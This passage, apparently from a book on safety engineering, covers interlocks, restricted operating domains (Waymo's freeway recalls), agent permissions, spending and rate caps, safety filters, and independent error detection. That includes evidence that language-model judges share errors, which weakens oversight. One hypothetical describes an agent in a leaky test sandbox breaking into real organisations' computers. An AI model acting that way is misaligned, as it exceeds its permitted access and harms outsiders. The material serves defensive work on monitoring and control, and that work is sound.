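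If the hazard has to stay, an interlock can block it under certain conditions. The designers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, left out the separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks used in an earlier model, the Therac-20, and relied on software checks. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found that the Therac-20 had contained a similar software error, but its circuits and interlocks stopped the beam, so the error did no more than blow fuses.

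After one overdose in Texas, the Therac-25's display showed a dose of only 6 units out of the 202 ordered. The operator pressed the key to continue, and the machine gave the patient a second overdose. A hardware interlock would have worked regardless of what the display showed, because it would not have relied on the software for its information, as the interlock on the Airbus at Warsaw did.

### Restricting the operating domain

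A restricted operating domain keeps a system away from conditions that it handles badly. Waymo used one in spring 2026 to deal with flooded roads. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes the defect. On faster roads, a car that detected a flooded lane might slow down without stopping, even if the water was too deep to cross.

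Waymo had not finished a software fix, so as an interim remedy it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. NHTSA records that all affected cars had these changes by 20 April. The new limits may still have been too loose. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

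A weather limit can use a forecast, so it doesn't rely on a car to judge the depth of a puddle. But a citywide forecast of heavy rain doesn't identify which streets will flood, so Waymo has to choose between suspending service on many dry streets and letting some cars reach flooded ones.

### Permissions, spending caps and reversible actions

A software agent's equivalent of an operating domain is its set of permissions. An agent that writes monthly sales reports needs to read the sales table, but not to change it, read the payroll or send email. If its account can only read that table, an agent that is mistaken about which database it is using can produce a wrong report but cannot destroy the data.

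Spending caps limit the damage from actions that the agent needs to take. Suppose an agent orders office supplies and mistakes the price of a single pen for the price of a box. With £500 on a prepaid card, it can waste at most £500. With a limit of £500 a day, it can waste £15,000 in 30 days if nobody checks the deliveries. A daily limit slows the loss, but only a fixed total caps it if nobody notices the failure. The bank should keep the running total, since an agent that misreads prices will probably keep inaccurate accounts. The cap also has to cover all sub-agents together, because ten sub-agents with a £500 card each could spend £5,000.

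Reversible actions let people correct a failure if they discover it soon enough. For example, an email agent might wrongly delete three important messages a day from a mailbox that keeps deleted messages for 30 days. If the user notices after 45 days, the agent will have deleted 135 messages, and she can recover only the last 90. A longer retention period would help, as long as the agent has no permission to empty the bin.

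### Speed limits matched to overseers

Industrial robots are an established example of a speed limit set for the overseer's benefit. International safety standards limit a robot arm to 250 millimetres per second when a technician works beside it in manual low-speed mode. This gives the technician a chance to step back or let go of the switch that keeps the arm running.

The same reasoning gives a speed limit for a remotely supervised car. In the earlier example, a person needed 3.3 seconds to notice a problem and stop the car, which then braked at 6 metres per second squared. At 25 metres per second, it needed 135 metres to stop. If the person can see a hazard only 100 metres ahead, the highest safe speed v satisfies

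3.3v + v² ÷ 12 = 100,

which gives about 20 metres per second. Cutting the speed by a fifth makes the stop possible with the same operator and the same brakes.

A software agent takes N = r × t actions before anyone can respond, where r is its actions per second and t is the response time in seconds. Carlucci and colleagues list a 30-minute monitoring delay among the doubtful points in AI companies' published safeguards. That delay may be too long for the speed at which agents act. At 5 actions a second, an agent completes 9,000 actions in 30 minutes. A company willing to review and undo at most 100 actions would have to slow the agent to one action every 18 seconds.

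Few companies would accept an agent that slow for every task, but the limit could apply only to actions that are hard to reverse. The limit also depends on monitoring detecting the failure by the end of the 30 minutes. If it doesn't, a slow agent does the same damage over a longer period, so a rate limit also needs a cap on the total.

### Safety filters

The limits described so far rule out whole classes of action. A safety filter instead checks each proposed action as it arises and changes only the unsafe ones. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes filters that switch to a backup controller from filters that adjust the original command.

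Simplex, a design that Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, uses switching. It has three parts:

- a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify;
- a simple controller, which performs less well but which engineers have verified;
- a monitor, which hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 12 metres per second, and the simple controller only brakes, at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 12² ÷ 12 = 12 metres to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the car covers 1.2 metres between checks. With a margin of 2 metres, the monitor must switch to the simple controller when the wall is 12 + 1.2 + 2 = 15.2 metres away. Until then, the complex controller can steer and accelerate freely, even if it has no record of the wall.

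Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the braking program, which can be far smaller than the driving software. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight control system had a sophisticated new control program and a simpler backup based on the long-proven 747.

Hobbs and colleagues note that switching designs usually handle only one or a few constraints at a time and can be more cautious than necessary. An adjusting filter can handle several constraints at once and changes the command it receives as little as possible. Engineers often build such a filter from a control barrier function.

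Write x for the state of the system, and choose a function h(x) that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. The safe set is then all the states where

h(x) ≥ 0.

The filter allows an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −a·h(x), with a > 0.

Here dh/dt is the rate of change of h, and a is a constant the designers choose, not the deceleration. The condition lets h fall quickly while it is large and more slowly as it approaches zero. At h = 0 the right-hand side is zero, so h cannot fall further. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, because after t seconds h is at least its starting value times e^(−at), which never drops below zero.

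For the car and the wall, let h = d − m, where d is the distance to the wall and m is a margin of 2 metres. A car approaching at speed v shortens the distance by v metres each second, so dh/dt = −v. The condition becomes

v ≤ a(d − m).

With a = 0.25 per second, the car may drive at up to 20 metres per second when it is 82 metres from the wall, and up to 10 when it is 42 metres away. If the driving software requests 8 metres per second at 42 metres, the filter passes the request unchanged. If it requests 15, the filter reduces it to 10.

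Real cars cannot change speed instantly, so the designers also have to choose a to suit the brakes. With a = 0.25, following the speed limit down from 20 metres per second requires a deceleration of a × v = 5 metres per second squared, which the car can manage. With a = 1, it would require 20, which the brakes could not deliver, so the filter's guarantee would not hold.

### When the filter's distance is wrong

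Suppose the distance sensor reads 10 metres too high, and the filter uses that reading. The table compares the speed the filter should permit with the speed it does permit, in metres per second.

| True distance (m) | Distance in the filter (m) | Correct speed limit | Speed the filter permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 92 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 42 | 52 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 22 | 32 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 16 | 1 | 3.5 |
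| 2 | 12 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

The car hits the wall at up to 2 metres per second while the filter calculates that the car is still 8 metres outside the margin. The mathematics is correct and the filter has no fault, but it has kept the wrong quantity above zero.

The Simplex monitor does worse with the same error. It switches to the simple controller when its reading falls to 15.2 metres, but the wall is then only 5.2 metres away. The controller brakes as hard as it can, and the car hits the wall at about 9 metres per second.

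A larger margin would have protected the car. If m were 12 metres, the filter would stop the car at a reading of 12 metres, when it was actually 2 metres from the wall. But a car with a working sensor would also stop 12 metres short, so it could never park against the wall. Designers who know the largest likely error can set the margin to cover it, but an unrecognised failure is often larger than anyone allowed for, as with Schiaparelli's error of 165 degrees. A separate sensor for the filter could reveal the error, provided the two sensors don't fail together.

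A filter can also lack a rule for a hazard, even when its measurements are correct. The function h in the example refers only to a wall. If the software doesn't represent a row of traffic cones as something to avoid, the filter won't keep the car behind them.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo's experience with construction zones shows the difference between making a car better at recognizing a hazard and keeping it off the roads where the hazard occurs. The company began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News.

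NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that in Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures to track closures better. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

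A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the car eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. Slade wrote that he had "felt utterly helpless" in a post reproduced in SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

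The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. According to the defect description, cars could enter construction zones and drive through them at speed because they failed to recognise the zone, because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The second cause means that a car might enter a closed lane to avoid another hazard, so the software could have detected the cones and still selected that lane. The recall form has a field for any warning that can occur, and Waymo left it blank.

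The version of the filing that NHTSA received on 17 June promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols". The amended version of 2 July lists what Waymo had done:

- The software recognises construction zones better and gives them more weight against other hazards.
- It slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a zone, and responds better to emergency vehicles there.
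- Waymo's operations identify planned construction zones better, so that cars are less likely to enter them.
- Remote staff can do more to help a car that has entered one.

The software changes help only if the car detects a possible construction zone. A list of planned closures doesn't depend on the car's sensors, but it omits lanes that crews close at short notice or in a different place than planned.

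Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, before passengers returned. It brought back public rides on 29 July, beginning in Phoenix (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

### The November incidents

Waymo cars soon entered closed lanes again. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which draws on a later recall filing, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

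The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass a traffic break. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that police cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind them and clear the road ahead. His first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes video of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it.

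The car did not treat the traffic break, an outside intervention, as an order. The officer's swerve probably worked because it put an obstacle in front of the car. Avoiding a vehicle directly ahead is a very general rule, and it applied even though the car had not responded correctly to the traffic break.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It called their freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new entries had come after Waymo's corrective actions in the spring. The restriction will stay until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its other markets on the same day but continued testing there with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026,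 *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, it followed a crash on 8 May, when a Waymo car stopped at an officer's signal. Passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer, and it moved off and collided with another vehicle. Waymo finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*, published after both recalls, still describes the freeway ban as in force.

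A fixed rule could require the car, once ordered to stop, to stay stopped until someone releases it. The car would then not need to see the officer continuously, but it would still have to recognise the first order. It might also wait a long time if the officer left without waving it on, so remote staff would need a way to release it.

The freeway ban requires much less of the software than the June remedy did. To comply, a car needs only its own position and a map of the freeways, and doesn't have to recognise cones or police manoeuvres. Either can be wrong, but freeways stay in place far longer than construction crews, which can move overnight.

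A software fix for a specific error had already proved unreliable in another Waymo recall. The company updated its cars in late 2025 to stop them from passing school buses with flashing red lights. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the update failed, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo replies that the Route 101 entries caused no collisions or injuries and were "largely isolated incidents". Potter reports that the company claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* cites an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found a crash rate 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix. The institute's researchers cautioned that differences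 in reporting make such comparisons difficult. The Los Angeles Times reports in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew.

These figures are good evidence about ordinary driving, which makes up nearly all the miles, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a car enters a construction zone at speed, because that is rare. The recall filing and the later counts add up to 24 recorded incidents, with no reported injuries. Even if one entry in ten injured somebody, there would be about an 8 per cent chance of no injuries in 24 entries. Several of the entries happened on the same day, perhaps at the same site, so the 24 provide less evidence than independent entries would.

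A restriction can also shift the danger elsewhere. Freeways have no crossings and few pedestrians, and human drivers have fewer fatal crashes per mile on them than on other roads. Cars barred from freeways drive more miles on city streets. Waymo's low crash rate there suggests that the added risk is small, and the construction workers on the freeway did not agree to take part in a test. The DMV's decision therefore seems justified for now, even though nobody was hurt.

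### Testing the boundary

A limit protects nobody if it isn't in force. Suppose a company is evaluating how well an AI agent can carry out cyberattacks. It gives the agent a network of practice computers that the engineers believe has no connection to the internet. If an engineer has left a connection open by mistake, the agent could break into a real organisation's computers while treating them as part of the evaluation.

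An agent inside a faulty boundary may have no evidence that anything is wrong, because a connection that should have failed succeeds just like a permitted one. The boundary's owner gets no alarm either, unless something else records the connection.

The system's owner can check whether a limit works by deliberately trying a harmless action that it forbids. Before an evaluation starts, for example, a script inside the test environment could try to contact an outside server that belongs to the owner. If the server receives the message, the environment is not isolated and the evaluation should not begin. The owner should repeat the test after every configuration change. A failed attempt shows only that the route the script tried is blocked, so testers also need to look for routes that the designers didn't think of.

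Permissions can also widen gradually. An engineer might give a read-only agent permission to change one table for a migration and forget to revoke it. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so nobody may notice the combined effect of many small exceptions. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public record describes the controls that enforce an agent's limits, including access controls, lists of permitted commands and sandboxes (restricted environments for running software), but not who writes the policy that each one enforces. The published frameworks also name someone who can expand an AI system's deployment but nobody who can narrow it. The companies may have filled these gaps internally.

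### Hazards nobody foresaw

The most common criticism of fixed limits is that designers cannot foresee every danger. Hogan expects "a million more what-ifs" from informal situations on the road, such as a stranger without a uniform waving a car through a red light, so a list of rules for them would never be complete.

Designers can avoid part of the problem by listing what a system may do instead of what it may not. An agent limited to 12 safe commands cannot use any others, including dangerous ones that nobody thought about, which a list of 50 forbidden commands would leave available. The permitted commands still need to be chosen carefully, because if one of them runs Python programs, the agent can do almost anything that Python can.

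Limits on energy, money or access also work without anyone listing the possible causes of failure. A card with a £500 limit caps the loss from a misread price, a duplicated order or a website that changed its currency. But it doesn't prevent the agent from spending £20 on something illegal. Broad limits work well against unforeseen causes but badly against unforeseen kinds of harm, so people still need some way to notice and stop harms the limits don't cover.

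### Caution and lost usefulness

A limit that blocks too many harmless actions can become dangerous, because people learn to bypass it. Leveson and Turner report that at one clinic the Therac machine stopped for minor dose faults around 40 times on some days. Operators could resume treatment with a single key, and they got used to pressing it. When a limit is this easy to override, most of its stops need to be warranted.

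A limit that works can still interrupt a system's task. Hobbs and colleagues tested a neural network that pointed a small satellite's sensor at a target while keeping it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into one test, the Sun came too close to the target. The satellite turned away and no longer pointed within 30 degrees of the target, as it was required to do. This kept the sensor safe but lost some observation time. The network had learned this behaviour in training, and the researchers left the performance of a separate safety filter to later work.

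They also argue that filters can make a system more useful. Without one, engineers may have to end a test as soon as the system approaches a limit, or not fly it at all. A filter lets them run an unproven controller closer to the limit and learn more from each flight. Waymo's restriction has a similar benefit on a larger scale, since the company still provides more than half a million trips a week on surface streets.

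A limit is worth its cost only if it prevents losses often enough. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance each month of making a mistaken purchase of £20,000. A £500 cap saves an average of 0.01 × £19,500 = £195 a month. If the cap also blocks four legitimate purchases a month, and an employee paid £40 an hour spends 15 minutes reviewing each, it costs £40 a month. The employee's review is a small approval loop for rare and expensive requests.

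If the chance of a mistake were 0.1 per cent, the cap would save only £19.50, which is less than it would cost. A company might reasonably want to raise the cap after a year without incident, but it should first audit a sample of purchases, because the year's record contains only the mistakes that somebody noticed. If the agent buys the wrong software licence every month and nobody checks, its record looks perfect. California now requires something similar of Waymo, which must provide evidence that its cars respond correctly, and not just show a period without injuries.

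## What independent error detection requires

Suppose an agent buys the wrong software licence every month. An auditor who reads only the agent's purchase records will see a sensible purchase each time, because the records repeat the agent's mistake. If she asks the staff which program they use, she will find the error. The staff are an independent detector because they do not share inputs, methods or faults with the system they check. Few detectors are fully independent. Two detectors from different companies can still read the same sensor, so designers have to check separately for shared inputs, shared methods and shared faults.

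### Six things to separate

A metal strip could serve as an independent detector for the thermostat with the stuck sensor. The strip bends as it warms, and at 35 degrees it bends far enough to break the heater's circuit.

| Part of independence | What the designer should ask | The metal strip |
|---|---|---|
| Separate inputs | Does any sensor, file or message feed both the system and the detector? | It responds to the air directly and does not use the thermostat's sensor |
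| A different method | Could one wrong assumption mislead both? | It relies on metal expanding, not on software |
| Separate power and computing | Could one power cut or crash disable both? | It needs neither power nor a computer |
| Different developers or training data | Did the same people or the same data shape both? | Another company makes it |
| A reference for what is correct | Where does the detector's standard come from? | Its maker fixed the limit at 35 degrees, whatever the dial shows |
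| Authority to act | Can the detector act without the system's consent? | It breaks the circuit itself |

The strip can still fail together with the thermostat's sensor if both sample the same air, even though they are wired separately. If both sit behind a curtain next to a cold window, both stay cool while the room overheats. The strip also detects only one kind of failure, and it will never trip in a room stuck at 33 degrees.

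Real detectors often lack either a separate input or the authority to act. A preview that takes its "live" or "test" label from the agent's settings file lacks a separate input, as does a residual computed from a single biased sensor. A remote operator who needs the car's permission to connect lacks authority. The wheel-speed signal that stopped the Cruise car as it dragged a pedestrian had both, although its designers meant it to detect vehicle faults.

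How independent a system's verifiers need to be from its builders depends on the harm the system could do. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers of critical systems, such as aircraft controls, set the level of technical and organisational independence according to how critical the system is.

### Shared causes

Take two detectors that each miss 1 per cent of failures. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is

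0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 0.01 per cent. Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as a power cut that turns off both. That cause makes both detectors miss 0.1 per cent of failures together. Each detector also misses another 0.9 per cent for reasons of its own, and these misses coincide only by chance. The joint rate is

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108,

or about 0.11 per cent, almost eleven times the rate for independent detectors. In general, if each detector misses a share p of failures and a fraction β of those misses has a common cause, two detectors jointly miss

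βp + (1 − β)²p².

The table gives the number of failures, out of a million, that every detector misses.

| Number of detectors | Independent misses | A tenth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,081 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

When detectors share a cause of failure, adding a third prevents only 80 more misses, and no number of detectors can bring the total below 1,000. Halving the misses from the shared cause, for instance by giving one detector a battery, lowers the total for two detectors from 1,081 to about 590. A designer who already has two detectors should usually look for shared causes of failure before buying a third.

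### False alarms

A detector also raises alarms when nothing is wrong. Suppose one operation in 10,000 fails, and a detector catches 99 per cent of failures but also raises an alarm on 1 per cent of healthy operations. In a million operations, it will catch 99 of the 100 failures and raise 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 in 100, are real. If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, staff will spend about 840 hours on them and may well start dismissing alarms without looking.

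A second detector can make this better or worse, depending on how designers combine the two.

| When the alarm sounds | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector reacts | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Either of two independent detectors reacts | 99.99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Both of two independent detectors react | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| Both react, but a tenth of their errors share a cause | 98 | 1,081 | 8% |

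If an alarm requires two detectors to react, the system misses one more failure than with one detector but raises 99 per cent fewer false alarms, provided that the detectors are independent. If they share a tenth of their false alarms, about 11 in 12 alarms are still false. Designers can get the same result with less computation by running a slow check, such as counting the records in a database, only on operations that a fast check has flagged.

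### Twenty-seven programs

Software engineers once hoped to get independence through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program. The versions run side by side and vote on each result, so the others can outvote a mistake in one. This works as well as simple arithmetic predicts only if the versions fail independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

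In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The specification was for software that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a reference program. A single wrong result counted as a failure.

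Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have coincided on about 127. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared faults came from the same gaps in understanding. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees or zero, and more than one programmer forgot one of those cases. Because of that fault, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the second never failed unless the first did too. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when numbers have limited precision. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities,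 and the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of them.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped propose N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. In their view, Knight and Leveson had measured the quality of a casual classroom exercise. They argued that the programs had been tested too little and that the problem was too small for the versions to differ much. They claimed that a disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults.

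Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. The critics' most recent study had not tested independence statistically. Its 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, leaving its six teams little room to write different programs. The strongest evidence for their reply came from a separate NASA experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Its team included one of the critics and used a development method close to theirs. According to Knight and Leveson, it also found that failures were not independent.

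Their reply also contains figures that favour voting. On a million inputs, an average single program failed about 700 times, while an average group of three failed about 40 times. The published counts imply that a group of three would have failed about once if the failures had been independent. Voting therefore made the software much more reliable, though far less reliable than it would have been with independent failures. Knight and Leveson had claimed no more than this, writing that their result applied to one problem and did not mean N-version programming never works.

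Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI coding agents in place of students. They used 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Using a different programming language didn't prevent this. Shape of Code counts 426 joint failures among the Pascal programs alone, and 424 each among the Python and Rust programs.

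Voting again reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. The benefit was very uneven. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, and the rest averaged about 416 failures each. This is likely because voting completely removes an error that only one program has but does nothing when two programs share it. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, the only reference that every program used.

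The choice of model seems to matter more than the choice of language. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell below 30 per cent when one model wrote all the programs.

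### Ariane 5

Copies of the same program do not protect against a fault in that program. The Ariane 5 rocket that broke up in June 1996 carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's motion. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup with identical hardware and software. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), both shut down about 37 seconds into the flight, less than a tenth of a second apart.

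The fault was in a routine that aligned the measuring platform before lift-off. The engineers had reused it from Ariane 4, where it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that a countdown interrupted late could restart quickly. Ariane 5 did not need this. The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit.

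The backup unit shut down first. The active unit followed for the same reason and sent the error message that the onboard computer mistook for flight data. Both units had detected an error, so strictly the system recognised the failure but responded badly. The designers had assumed that any error would come from a random hardware fault, in which case switching to the other unit makes sense. If random faults independently disable each unit on one flight in 1,000, both fail on only one flight in a million. But the two units ran identical software, so a number too large for one unit to handle would make both fail.

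The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board pointed out that the units could have kept sending their best estimate of the rocket's attitude. It recommended assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods demonstrate that it is correct.

### Correlated errors between language models

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another's work, and they often choose a model from a different company in the hope that its errors will be independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity between models' mistakes. In one set of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from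 different companies and had different designs.

A model judging another model's answers will mark a wrong answer as right if both hold the same false belief. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from the same company. The judges also underestimated stronger models, because a judge that gets a question wrong cannot give credit for the right answer.

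Simple agreement between models exaggerates how alike they are, since two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently, they will be both right or both wrong on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent

of questions. Researchers subtract this expected agreement and divide by the largest excess that is possible:

similarity = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected).

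If the models are in fact both right or both wrong on 91 per cent of questions, their similarity is 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model assigned to each answer.

Goel and colleagues found that all nine models they tested as judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51 per cent to the small Qwen model's 41. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

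### Panels of judges

A panel of judges doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A standard formula converts k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is about 2.2. However many judges of this kind a company adds, n cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

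All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. A second test, in which judges compared pairs of answers, still gave only 2.0 effective votes.

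Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each picked the better of two answers 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56 and coincided 7.7 times as often as independent errors would. If two models are each wrong in 8 per cent of cases, independent errors would coincide in 0.64 per cent. At 7.7 times that rate, the models' errors coincide in about 5 per cent, so the second model catches fewer than half of the first one's errors.

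A panel of six leading models was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker models, which were smaller and openly available, raised this to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models alone. The mixed panel did best on another set of questions, where the leading models had less of an advantage. Independent judges that are often wrong can outvote more accurate ones, so designers need to measure both how accurate the judges are and how much their errors overlap.

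Changing the type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with two decision models, another type of judge, and finds that errors also correlate across the two types. The data were not sufficient to determine why, but possible causes include similar training, unstated marking conventions and disagreement among the human markers.

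All these studies test judges on questions with an answer key. None measures how often a model catches another agent's failures in live work, where the judge could also run tests or inspect files. They are still good evidence against treating agreement between models as confirmation, especially when every model reads the same report from the agent.

### Tests, receipts and direct queries

Evidence from outside the models can be a better way to detect errors. Suppose a company tells an agent to pay a £480 invoice from Harper Ltd, and the agent mistakenly pays Harpers Ltd, a different supplier.

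| Check | Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| A second model reads the agent's report | "Harper's invoice paid" looks right | The report is plausible |
| A test of the payment software | Passes | The software can send payments correctly |
| A receipt from the bank | £480 sent to Harpers Ltd | The bank carried out the order it received |
| A query of the company's bank balance | £480 lower | Some payment of that size went out |
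| A query to Harper Ltd about the invoice | Still unpaid | The intended result did not happen |

Finding the mistake requires comparing the payee on the receipt with the invoice. A program could do this by checking the account number on the receipt against the supplier register, as long as it does not use the agent's copy of the register.

The query to Harper Ltd is the most useful because it checks where the result should appear. It also detects failures with other causes, such as a payment that the bank later returned. However, Harper's records may lag by a day, so a query made too soon would raise a false alarm. A query can also miss a failure that happens later, as in the database repair, where the test entry succeeded moments before the fault returned. Repeating the query later takes little effort.

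A direct query also needs its own connection and credentials, or it may go to the same wrong server that the agent used and confirm the change the agent reported.

### A simple checker beside a complex system

Checking a result is often much easier than producing it. Suppose a program plans how 20 vans should deliver 300 parcels. Finding a good plan requires a long search through possible routes, using software that few people can fully verify. A checker only needs to confirm that each parcel is on exactly one van, no van carries more than 800 kilograms and no route takes longer than eight hours. A programmer can write this checker in a few dozen lines of code, and a colleague can read all of them.

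Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that when engineers cannot establish that a component is reliable, another component must compensate for it. This could be a guard that checks the system while it runs and that engineers can verify thoroughly. They criticise AI companies' safety frameworks for relying instead on adjustments to the model itself. The Simplex architecture uses a checker of this type and switches to a simple controller when the system nears a limit. Protection systems in nuclear plants also work this way. They check that pressure, temperature, flow and neutron flux stay within limits, because these are easier to measure than the detailed state of the reactor's core.

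A checker can verify only what its rules cover and its inputs record. The parcel checker cannot detect a wrong address or a shorter route. If the parcel list records a 50-kilogram parcel as 5 kilograms, the checker will accept an overloaded van. Scales at the depot gate would detect the overload because they weigh the van without relying on the list.

Someone also has to choose the right rules, which may be harder than writing the checker. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify the aircraft's systems against the safety requirements. The failures came from the requirements themselves. On the 737 MAX, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor, and a perfect checker would have confirmed that MCAS followed its specification.

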